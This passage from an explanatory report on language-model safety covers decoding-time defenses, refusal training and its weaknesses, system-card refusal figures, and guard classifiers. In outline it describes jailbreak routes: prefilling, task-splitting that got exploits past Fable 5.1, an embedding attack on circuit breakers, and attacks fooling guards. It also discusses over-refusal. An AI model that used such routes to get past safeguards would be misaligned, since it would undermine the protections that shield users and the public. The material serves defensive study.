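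The share of drafted tokens that survive this check, which Wang and colleagues call the match ratio, serves as an alarm. On a harmless question both models usually want to answer, so the ratio is high. On a jailbreak the large model may comply while the expert refuses, and the ratio drops. The decoder recalculates it every seven tokens and chooses between two schemes:

- When the ratio is high, the decoder uses the tokens that both models rank highly. If the large model's favorites are not among them, it relies on the large model's list, so a weak expert can't veto a good answer.
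- When the ratio is low, the decoder pools the top 10 tokens of each model and gives the expert more weight. A refusal can then win even if the large model ranked it very low.

The table shows the success rate of a prefilling attack with 20 supplied tokens on 330 harmful requests, the score on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and the time per token relative to the unprotected model. "Fine-tuning" means training the large model itself the way Wang and colleagues trained the expert.

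| Model | Method | Attack success (%) | GSM8K (%) | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | No protection | 34.2 | 15.9 | 1.00 |
| Llama-2-7B | SafeDecoding | 34.6 | 14.6 | 1.03 |
| Llama-2-7B | Fine-tuning | 4.5 | 11.6 | 1.00 |
| Llama-2-7B | SSD | 5.8 | 13.7 | 0.89 |
| Llama-2-13B | No protection | 32.4 | 32.3 | 1.00 |
| Llama-2-13B | SafeDecoding | 30.6 | 31.5 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-13B | SSD | 5.5 | 26.5 | 0.71 |
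| Vicuna-7B | No protection | 68.8 | 24.6 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | SafeDecoding | 68.8 | 15.5 | 1.07 |
| Vicuna-7B | Fine-tuning | 26.7 | 11.0 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | SSD | 10.3 | 22.4 | 0.92 |

SSD blocks most of these attacks and speeds up generation. It also adds few false refusals. On XSTest, Llama-2-7B's false refusal rate rose from 20.0 to 20.8 percent, as scored by the language-model judge. On the newer Llama-3.1-8B, SSD cut attack success from 49.8 to 5.9 percent but also lowered the GSM8K score from 81.8 to 75.2. Fine-tuning cut attack success to 1.5 percent but lowered the GSM8K score to 10.3. That training recipe evidently damaged the model, so it is a weak baseline.

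SSD does worse than SafeDecoding against some attacks. On Vicuna, 18 percent of the prompts rewritten by a language model and 10 percent of the optimized ones still succeeded under SSD, compared with 4 and 0 percent under SafeDecoding. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the small expert's conversational style differs too much from Vicuna's. SSD also requires the expert to share the large model's vocabulary.

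### Detecting, rolling back and rewriting

Reweighting every answer can badly damage harmless ones. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *CARE* with contrastive decoding on Qwen2.5-7B. They multiplied the raw scores of an uncensored version of the model by a strength setting and subtracted the result from the normal version's scores. Raising the strength from 0 to 1 cut harmful answers from 12.3 to 6.6 percent, but the quality of answers that had needed no correction fell almost to zero. The two versions probably score fluent wording in much the same way, so subtracting at full strength also cancels the scores that keep sentences fluent.

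CARE corrects text only after a guard model finds a problem. The service withholds the latest 40 tokens from the user, and the guard checks the text every 20 tokens. If the guard flags the text, the decoder deletes the withheld tokens, restores the model's earlier state and rewrites the passage, up to five times. The rewrite can use contrastive decoding or another method. In the version Hu and colleagues recommend, the model writes a short criticism of its own answer, starting with an apology, and continues from there.

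The test used questions from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Quality is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o, acting as the judge, preferred the model's answer to its own. The wait is the average number of tokens the user has to wait for, including the initial 40.

| Method | Harmful answers (%) | Quality (%) | Wait (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding on every answer | 6.6 | 0.0 | – |
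| Rollback, then ordinary sampling | 10.1 | 58.3 | 66 |
| Rollback, then contrastive decoding | 4.6 | 49.6 | 58 |
| Rollback, then self-criticism | 4.5 | 56.0 | 57 |

Ordinary sampling after a rollback helps little, since the same model continues from nearly the same text and tends to repeat the violation. With a 20-token buffer, the rate of harmful answers leveled off at about 4.5 percent no matter how many times the model retried. A larger buffer lowered the rate to about 1 percent, probably because the rollback removed more of the text that had led to the violation, but users then had to wait for about 120 tokens to be generated.

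These results depend on the guard recognizing the violation. BeaverTails also consists mostly of plain questions, so the test doesn't show how well the method would resist prompts written to fool the guard.

Saglam and Kalogerias rewrite the whole answer instead of its latest part. If a moderation classifier gives the answer a high harm score, their method slightly changes the numerical encoding of the prompt and has the model answer again, much as Safe Text Embedding Guidance does for images. On Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier flagged 218 of 2,000 answers to adversarial prompts before the procedure and none after. The procedure repeats for up to ten rounds until that same classifier gives a low score, so this result shows that the method can get low scores from the classifier but doesn't establish that every answer is harmless. Each corrected prompt took about 12 seconds.

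### Keeping refusals at high temperature

A decoder setting can also weaken a policy by accident. Writers often raise the temperature to get more varied text. A temperature of 2 replaces each token's probability with its square root, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the first token of a refusal has a probability of 95 percent and the only alternative has 5 percent, the alternative's probability rises to 19 percent.

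Howard and colleagues measured how sampling affects refusals in seven models of up to 27 billion parameters, using 2,650 prompts from three safety benchmarks. They first recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, where the decoder always picks the most likely token. At a temperature of 2, the models still refused 91.9 percent of those prompts on average. With ten samples per prompt, 14.5 to 38.2 percent of the refused prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal.

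Refusal-gated decoding starts with a short greedy draft and compares it with a list of typical refusal openings. If the draft continues to match, the service returns the greedy refusal. At the first mismatch, the decoder discards the draft and samples from the original prompt at the chosen temperature. The method raised the share of preserved refusals to 98.3 percent and added 2 to 4 percent to the response time for prompts that the model doesn't refuse. A version that first checks the model's internal activations, and often skips the draft, added at most 0.5 percent.

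The method preserves the model's existing refusals, including mistaken ones, but doesn't teach it to refuse anything new. Howard and colleagues show the difference by comparing the method with SafeDecoding on Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 2. The table gives percentages for JailbreakBench, XSTest and WildJailbreak, which each contain harmful and harmless prompts.

| Method | Harmful refused: JailbreakBench | Harmful refused: XSTest | Harmful refused: WildJailbreak | Harmless answered: JailbreakBench | Harmless answered: XSTest | Harmless answered: WildJailbreak |
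|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 86.3 | 91.3 | 71.9 | 88.1 | 88.5 | 93.0 |
| Refusal-gated decoding | 92.3 | 96.3 | 75.7 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 91.9 |
| SafeDecoding | 99.7 | 98.1 | 93.4 | 33.9 | 56.2 | 70.9 |

SafeDecoding refuses many more of the adversarial WildJailbreak prompts, but answers only a third of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to SafeDecoding, because the available expert model was made for Llama 3, not Llama 3.1.

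### Guidance for text diffusion models

Some language models generate text by diffusion. They start with a row of blanks and fill in several positions at each step, so a developer can guide the whole text at once, as with an image. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* does this with a collection of 500 to 1,000 unsafe texts. At each early step, the method compares the unfinished text with every unsafe one, position by position, and gives more weight to those that share more tokens. The weighted texts yield a probability $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ for each token at each blank, and the method changes the model's own probability $p$ to

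$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p\left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{unsafe}}}\right)^{\beta}$$

This is the DExperts formula with the model as its own expert and the unsafe texts as the anti-expert. The strength $\beta$ increases as the unfinished text becomes more similar to the unsafe texts.

On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the method reduced the share of unsafe outputs from 38.4 to 32.6 percent for the model MDLM and from 19.8 to 14.8 percent for the larger LLaDA. On harmless prompts, a measure of similarity to reference texts hardly changed for MDLM. The method had a similar rate of unsafe output to one that generates eight texts in parallel and keeps the safest, and it was about 29 times faster.

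Results against jailbreaks were uneven. For LLaDA-1.5, the success rate of one attack designed for diffusion models fell from 43.6 to 29.0 percent, but the rate for another fell only from 64.3 to 62.8 percent. Matching tokens by position is a likely weakness, because a paraphrase of an unsafe text can share few tokens with the original.

On plain harmful prompts, the guidance also cut LLaDA-Instruct's refusal rate from 87.4 to 6.6 percent, yet the share of harmful answers stayed at about 4 percent. The model may have given safe, useful answers instead of refusing, or it may have written text that was neither a refusal nor an answer. The two rates aren't enough to tell which happened. The paper also says that its automatic judges may be sensitive to style, and it describes the method as "not a safety certificate".

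### Larger models

Very little is known about how these methods would work on frontier models. The only test here that included models as large as 27 billion parameters measured whether they still refuse requests at a high sampling temperature. The experiments with SafeDecoding, SSD, CARE and the Safety-Aware Denoiser used models of 13 billion parameters or fewer. Most of the methods need the model's full next-token probabilities or control over its decoder, so outside researchers generally can't test them on closed models.

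The small-model results may not hold for frontier models. SSD relies on an expert much weaker than the model it steers, and that gap would be far wider with a frontier model. Llama-2-13B lost more on GSM8K than Llama-2-7B did with the same expert. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so a method that steers the first two tokens would affect the start of the reasoning rather than the start of a refusal. Howard and colleagues ran their models without such reasoning. The main experiments also used existing prompts and attacks, so they don't measure how often an attacker would succeed by tuning a prompt to the decoding rule.

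## How do language models learn to refuse, and when do they fail to?

Developers teach a language model to refuse by training it on examples of refusals and then rewarding answers that are safe and helpful. This works well on plainly harmful requests but tends to fail when an attacker disguises the request or gets the model to begin a harmful answer. Recent models resist such attempts much better than older ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3 percent of a set of adversarial prompts about high-risk biology without external classifiers.

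### Examples and rewards

Refusal training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer pairs prohibited requests with good refusals and trains the model to make those refusals more likely, token by token. The training data also includes ordinary requests with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals could learn to refuse everything.

Preference training comes next. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same request, and the developer trains a reward model to give the better answer a higher score. In the usual formula, the probability that a judge prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends on the difference between their scores:

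$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

An answer that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88 percent probability of being preferred. The language model then writes many answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common shortcut, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

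With separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the training objective can take this form:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,h(x,y) + \lambda\, s(x,y)\,\big] - \beta D$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the answer, $h$ is its helpfulness and $s$ its harmlessness. $D$ measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their values before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving them. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much helpfulness to trade for harmlessness.

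Suppose a detailed answer to a risky question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, while a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1. If $\lambda$ is the weight on harmlessness and we leave out the penalty, the answer earns $0.9 + 0.4\lambda$ and the refusal earns $0.1 + \lambda$, so the refusal earns more once $\lambda$ is above 1.33. Now suppose the grader treats a history teacher's harmless question about field surgery as somewhat risky and gives a good answer only 0.8 for harmlessness. With the other scores unchanged, the refusal earns more once $\lambda$ is above 4. A developer who sets $\lambda$ at 5 to suppress minor violations therefore also trains the model to refuse the history teacher. Over-refusal benchmarks are designed to catch this mistake.

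Developers have tried several alternatives to giving harm a single fixed weight in training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes Safe RLHF, which sets a limit on the average harm score. Training raises the weight on harm, $\lambda$, when the average exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards split the policy into clauses, which give the model more specific feedback than one overall score.

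### Reasoning over a written policy

Examples and scores convey a policy only indirectly. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 and used for its o1 and o3 models, trains the model on the rules themselves. It relies on models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

The developer gives a model a request, the part of the policy that covers it and an instruction to consult that policy. The model reasons about how the rules apply, then complies or refuses. A judge model with access to the same policy filters out examples with unsafe answers. The developer then deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the original requests, reasoning and answers. Because the reasoning refers to rules that are no longer in the prompt, the model has to learn them. The developer then trains the model further with reinforcement learning.

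In principle, a model trained this way can apply an exception that no training example covered, such as one for historical scenes of injury. But it can still misjudge the kind of request it has received. Yuan and colleagues worded a request to o3 in two ways, each asking for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. When the request read like an engineering exercise, o3 gave a full answer with specific components. When the wording sounded slightly more suspicious, o3 cited the weapons policy in its reasoning and refused, although the information would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

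### Why a disguise can work

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt explained such failures in two ways that have shaped much of the later research. One explanation, which they called competing objectives, is that a model learns to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse, and these objectives can conflict. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean breaking an apparently harmless instruction, and the model sometimes follows the instruction instead of refusing.

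The other explanation is mismatched generalization. A model learns its general abilities from a wide range of text, including rare languages and encodings, but its refusal training covers a much narrower range. It may therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model, because a larger model acquires abilities that the old safety training didn't cover.

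### Safety in the first few tokens

Refusal training can also be shallow, mainly changing how an answer begins. Suppose that before training, a model starts to comply with 90 percent of harmful requests and finishes 95 percent of the harmful answers it starts, so it produces a harmful answer 85.5 percent of the time. If training cuts the chance of a compliant opening to 1 percent but changes nothing else, that rate drops to 0.95 percent and the model looks very safe. But an attacker who can supply the opening still gets a harmful answer 95 percent of the time.

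In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues compared the safety-trained versions of Llama-2 and Gemma with their base models. On harmful answers, the two versions' token probabilities differed greatly at the first few positions and much less afterward. When given the opening words of a refusal, the base models usually went on to refuse, even though they had received no refusal training. Much of what refusal training added was therefore the tendency to produce those opening words.

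Qi and colleagues proposed deepening refusal training with examples in which a harmful answer begins and then turns into a refusal. The small expert model in Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding learned to break off harmful answers in a similar way. Qi and colleagues also designed a fine-tuning loss that limits changes to the model's probabilities at the early positions, so that later training for another purpose is less likely to erase the refusals. The loss protects a customer who fine-tunes a model in good faith, but people who hold the weights can use a different one.

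Later work supports the idea that safety training can affect more than the opening of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary DPO with a staged version, Staged-Competence, measuring how strongly each suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Between token positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with the staged method. Models trained with the staged method also resisted prefilling attacks better, as one would expect if they no longer depended on the opening.

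A model may also continue a harmful answer even when its activations contain enough information to identify the harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. A linear classifier could separate harmful from harmless answers using the model's activations at that marker, and the separation became clearer as the text got longer. The same signal was much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer.

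### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers act on those internal states directly. Zou and colleagues introduced the method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). It trains the model so that harmful text no longer produces the activations from which the model would continue it. Let $u$ be the original model's activations and $v$ the new model's activations for the same text. The training loss has two parts:

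$$\mathcal{L} = a\,\max\big(0, \cos(u_{\text{harmful}}, v_{\text{harmful}})\big) + b\,\lVert u_{\text{ordinary}} - v_{\text{ordinary}} \rVert$$

The cosine is 1 when the activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original activations for a harmful passage are (1, 0), new activations of (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6 and still produce a loss, while (0, 1) has a cosine of 0 and produces none. The other term keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. The weights $a$ and $b$ change during training to shift the emphasis from disrupting harmful activations to preserving ordinary ones.

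The harmful state triggers the disruption, so the method doesn't depend on how the request is worded or how the answer begins. Zou and colleagues gave the start of a harmful answer to versions of Llama-3-8B with and without circuit breakers, and the two versions' activations diverged as intended. The disruption may leave the user with broken text instead of a refusal. The researchers suggest that a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, could detect the disruption, stop the answer and display an explanation.

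The ordinary text includes refusals so that the model keeps its ability to refuse. Leaving them out made the model more robust but less capable.

The original claims about the robustness of models with circuit breakers were too strong. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports a 100 percent success rate against these models after a few simple changes to an existing attack. The attack changes the numerical encodings of the input, which someone typing into a chat window can't do, and Schwinn acknowledges that the result may not carry over to ordinary prompts. But it does show that the harmful abilities were still in the weights, much as inputs found by search can bring back erased concepts in image models.

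### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI took a different approach to brittleness with GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues argue that refusal training teaches a model when to refuse but too little about what makes an answer unsafe. Their method, safe-completion training, keeps the first stage of deliberative alignment but lets the model answer in full, give general guidance without operational details, or decline with a short reason and an alternative.

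The reward in the next stage is a product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation or a safer way to reach the user's goal. A detailed answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 that seriously violates the policy has a safety score of 0, so it earns $0.9 \times 0 = 0$. A bare refusal with a helpfulness of 0.1 and a safety score of 1 earns 0.1, and a safe overview with a helpfulness of 0.6 and the same safety score earns 0.6. Because the scores are multiplied, helpfulness can't make up for a severe violation, whereas enough of it could under a weighted sum.

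Multiplying the two scores still lets the model trade some compliance for helpfulness. A very helpful answer with a small violation might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for compliance, giving 0.72, which is higher than the safe overview's score. How strictly the model follows the policy therefore depends on how much the grader lowers the compliance score for borderline content.

OpenAI also had to rewrite its policy on illicit behavior. The old policy prohibited answering requests for advice or instructions on wrongdoing. The new one prohibits answers that would make a harmful act materially easier to carry out. The model may give a general overview of how car thieves work, but not precise instructions. If users state that they intend harm, the model should refuse to give even general information.

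To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. A reasoning model graded the answers and sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and dual-use. A dual-use request seems legitimate, but a detailed answer could help someone do harm.

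In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illicit behavior. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on every type of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones, but this is weaker evidence for the effect of the training because the two models differ in many other ways.

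The remaining failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the grader rated 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. These are shares of the unsafe answers only, so they measure how severe the failures were but not how frequent.

Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale in the controlled pair. Much of that gain follows from the scale, which gives a plain refusal 1 point, safety education 2 and a useful alternative 3, so a model trained to offer alternatives was almost certain to score higher.

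The human ratings are more convincing, because the reviewers used their own judgment, without seeing OpenAI's policy. Three to five people compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior.

| Comparison | Training | Answers rated safe (%) | Judged more helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | Refusal | 87 | 30 |
| Controlled pair | Safe completion | 90 | 53 |
| o3 | Refusal | 85 | 32 |
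| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe completion | 90 | 56 |

Ties make up the rest of the helpfulness column. All of these tests used OpenAI's own prompts, taken from real use, so they provide little evidence of how well the method works against an attacker who adapts to it.

### What a refusal can do that a block can't

A post-hoc classifier can only release or withhold an answer, but the model can give a partial one. If a history teacher asks about poison gas in 1916, the model can describe the symptoms and how doctors treated them, leave out how to make the gas, and explain the omission. Because the same model decides what to leave out and writes the rest, the answer can still be coherent and useful.

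Developers can add explanations to refusals without making the model more likely to comply. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers the model's activations so that it still declines the same requests but explains why and suggests something constructive.

A model can also adjust its refusals to the user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests when the service has flagged a user as potentially high risk, and to apply stricter limits to users under 18. But users supply much of the context themselves, and a model can't check whether someone who claims to be a teacher is one.

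### Refusal figures from late 2026

Companies publish refusal figures in system cards, documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards. These figures may cover the model alone, the model with the provider's standing instructions (the system prompt), or the full service with its external classifiers. Results can differ greatly between these setups, and the two largest American developers report different combinations of them.

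Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports tests of harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It compares the bare model with the model under the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Neither version includes the classifiers that run in production. A response counts as harmless if it doesn't facilitate the harm requested.

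| Model | Harmless responses, model alone (%) | Harmless responses, with system prompt (%) | Benign requests refused, model alone (%) | Benign requests refused, with system prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67 | 99.53 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Opus 5 | 96.34 | 98.54 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67 | 99.20 | 0.59 | 1.54 |
| Fable 5 | 96.94 | 99.54 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The system prompt cut Fable 5.1's failure rate on harmful requests from 5.33 to 0.47 percent and caused very few additional refusals of benign ones. A developer who uses the model without such instructions gets much weaker protection.

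In many of its failures, Fable 5.1 refused the explicit request but then added related operational details in an attempt to reduce harm. In one case, it declined to name a dose for an injection but described how to inject more safely. Many of these answers discouraged drug use, and some count as failures only because Anthropic grades such answers strictly.

Refusing consistently is harder in long conversations. The model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier, and it was slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to voice an extremist persona when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. In extended conversations about child safety, the model behaved appropriately throughout in 84 percent of cases without the system prompt and in all cases with it.

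Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, shows the same tension in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, without production safeguards, the model helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model compared, but refused malicious requests least often.

OpenAI's figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's because they come from a harder test. Attacker models wrote a fixed set of adversarial prompts, and the table gives the percentage of attacks in which the tested model, without production classifiers, refused to provide unsafe help.

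| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Biology, severe | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6 | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the attackers had designed their prompts to defeat earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.8 percent doesn't measure its performance on ordinary requests. Memorizing known attacks doesn't fully explain the GPT-6 results, since half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. The GPT-6 models also did better than their predecessors against attackers that adjusted their approach over several turns. OpenAI warns that some of the higher scores for Luna, the smallest of the three,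 may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

In deployed products, these refusals are only one layer of enforcement. OpenAI's *path to astra* also lists external classifiers and later detection of abuse. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two November releases share the same underlying model, and Fable is open to everyone because its external safeguards in cybersecurity and biology are stronger.

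The outside tests Anthropic reports for Fable 5.1 with its safeguards in place cover only cybersecurity. An automated attacker built by the testing company Gray Swan tried 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on only two, both dual-use. Human testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on the model and found no universal jailbreak. In ten sessions, they split a prohibited task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, and Fable 5.1 helped with those pieces without detecting the overall goal. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, with a less capable model supplying the critical steps each time.

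## How well do classifiers catch prohibited text?

Classifiers can stop most attacks in a narrow domain, but they miss much more under a broad policy. Anthropic's classifiers for chemical weapons cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to under 5 percent. Five open guard models that cover many kinds of harm missed between 11 and 72 percent of harmful texts in an October 2026 test. Government experts have found universal jailbreaks for every system they have tested, though finding them took hours instead of minutes for the best-defended systems.

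### From a written policy to a verdict

A guard model is usually a language model fine-tuned to classify text. Training starts with a written policy. The policy for Qwen3Guard, a family of open guard models, covers eight kinds of harmful content, including violence, sexual content and copyright violations. A ninth category covers prompts that attempt a jailbreak.

The developer then needs examples of permitted and prohibited text. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a partly synthetic set of 1.19 million examples. Language models wrote prompts for every category, and the Qwen team paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that look similar. For example, "How to make a bomb" is paired with "How to make a cake", so the classifier can't simply learn to flag the word "make". Models with refusal training rarely write harmful answers, so the team used base models to write them.

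Several larger Qwen models then voted on the labels. To find borderline cases, the team split the data in half and trained a strict guard and a loose guard on one half. Both guards labeled the other half, and examples on which they disagreed were labeled "controversial". An operator can run the finished guard in strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or in loose mode, which lets it through.

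Many guards output a probability that text is prohibited, so the operator must also choose a threshold. Suppose the history teacher's paragraph on field surgery scores 0.4 and a disguised request for weapons advice scores 0.35. A threshold of 0.5 allows both, and one of 0.3 blocks both. No threshold can allow the paragraph and block the request, because the paragraph scores higher, so fixing the error requires a better classifier.

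### How open guards score

Most comparisons of guards use the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) with recall $R$ (the share of harmful texts that the guard flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The Qwen team compared guard models on seven sets of English prompts and seven sets of English answers. The table gives average F1 scores, multiplied by 100.

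| Guard | Prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma (27B) | 70.0 | 65.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 75.9 | 67.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 79.4 | 70.7 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen (7B) | 87.0 | 74.0 |
| NemoGuard (8B) | 82.9 | 78.1 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 85.8 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 88.1 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 90.0 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming (8B) | 88.3 | 81.1 |

Qwen3Guard's averages overstate the performance an operator would get, because they use whichever mode scored higher on each benchmark, while an operator has to pick one. In strict mode on every benchmark, the 8B model averages 86.2 on prompts, slightly below PolyGuard, and 83.6 on answers, which is barely different from its original average.

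Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes score so differently on prompts because the benchmarks follow different policies. On the Aegis benchmark, the 8B model scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, it scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. Some of a guard's apparent errors therefore reflect differences between its policy and the benchmark's. The gap is extreme on the Qwen team's own Chinese benchmark of politically sensitive topics, where Qwen3Guard scores 88.6 on prompts and Llama Guard 3 scores 19.8, presumably because the two guards were trained on very different rules about politics.

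OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-safeguard handles such differences by taking the policy as an input. The developer writes the rules in the system prompt and can change them without retraining the model, which reasons about the rules before giving a verdict. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, measured the ordinary error rates of gpt-oss-safeguard and four smaller guards on texts from public datasets. The smaller guards each classified 600 harmful and 600 harmless texts, and gpt-oss-safeguard classified 200 of each.

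| Guard | Harmful texts missed (%) | Harmless texts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 10.7 | 27.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 37.7 | 15.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 43.5 | 12.0 |
| Shieldstral (3B) | 50.0 | 6.7 |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 72.0 | 2.8 |

The guards that miss less prohibited text also flag more harmless text, so much of the difference between them may come from how strict they are. F1 scores don't show this tradeoff. These error rates give Qwen3Guard an F1 of about 82 and gpt-oss-safeguard about 67, even though Qwen3Guard wrongly flags more than twice as many harmless texts. The harmless texts included borderline prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench, which probably raised the rate of false flags. The result for gpt-oss-safeguard depends on the policy Kanwat wrote for it. All five guards did far worse under deliberate attack, and for each one Kanwat found a type of attack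 that got at least 93 percent of the flagged texts through.

### Judging an answer before it is finished

An output-only classifier receives the answer without the prompt, while a whole-exchange classifier receives both. Leaving out the prompt makes the classifier hard to influence through the wording of the request, but it can then miss a prohibited answer whose meaning depends on the prompt, such as one written in code words the prompt defines.

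Rerunning an ordinary guard as an answer grows takes a lot of computation. If the service resubmits the whole text every 32 tokens, the guard processes 16,896 tokens for a 1,024-token answer. A streaming guard keeps its earlier calculations and processes each token once.

Training a streaming guard is harder, because most datasets have one label for the whole answer and don't mark where the harm begins. The Qwen team located that point automatically. For each position in a harmful answer, several models wrote possible continuations, and the ordinary Qwen3Guard classified the results. If it classified at least 85 percent as unsafe or controversial, a larger model judged the text up to that position without any continuation. The team marked the first position that failed both tests as the start of the harmful part. The second test is necessary because models may continue a harmless opening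 in a harmful way.

A streaming guard also has many more chances to raise a false alarm. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes the usual scoring rule, which counts an answer as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point. If a guard wrongly flags 0.01 percent of harmless tokens and its errors are independent, it has a 9.5 percent chance of stopping a harmless 1,000-token answer. Qwen3Guard's streaming version therefore requires two unsafe verdicts in a row. It scores two to three points lower on answers than the version that waits for the full text.

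The streaming guard usually detects harmful text soon after it appears. People marked the first harmful sentence in 813 answers, and the guard raised its first alarm within that sentence in about 86 percent of them. Detection was harder in 569 examples that included the model's reasoning, where the guard detected the harm within 128 tokens about 67 percent of the time.

Newer guards can learn from less detailed labels. *Kelp* (2025) presents a guard that uses the protected model's internal activations and learns from labels on whole answers. In the paper's own comparison, it beat the streaming Qwen3Guard on most of the public datasets tested. The guard in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) forecasts harm in the text still to come, which is close to the look-ahead probability that a perfect guide would need. It learns from continuations scored by Qwen3Guard, so it may repeat that guard's mistakes.

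When a streaming classifier stops an answer, the user typically sees it break off, perhaps in the middle of a sentence. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a different process for the two larger models. If the model's internal activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the service first pauses the text while a separate check examines it. The answer then either resumes or ends, so a false alarm may cause only a short delay.

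GPT-5.6 has a two-tier monitor. A fast classifier identifies conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard decides whether to block the response. On a deliberately difficult test set, the full system caught 94.8 percent of high-risk biology cases and 80.6 percent of high-risk cybersecurity cases. These are recall figures, so they don't measure how much permitted content the monitor blocks.

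### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) focuses on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its written policy, called a constitution, lists both permitted and prohibited topics. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and prohibits explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes requests and answers for each topic. Other models then translate them, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. When the policy changes, the developers can generate a new training set from the revised version.

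The system has one classifier for the prompt and a streaming, output-only classifier for the answer. After every token, the second classifier predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful. Its training loss is

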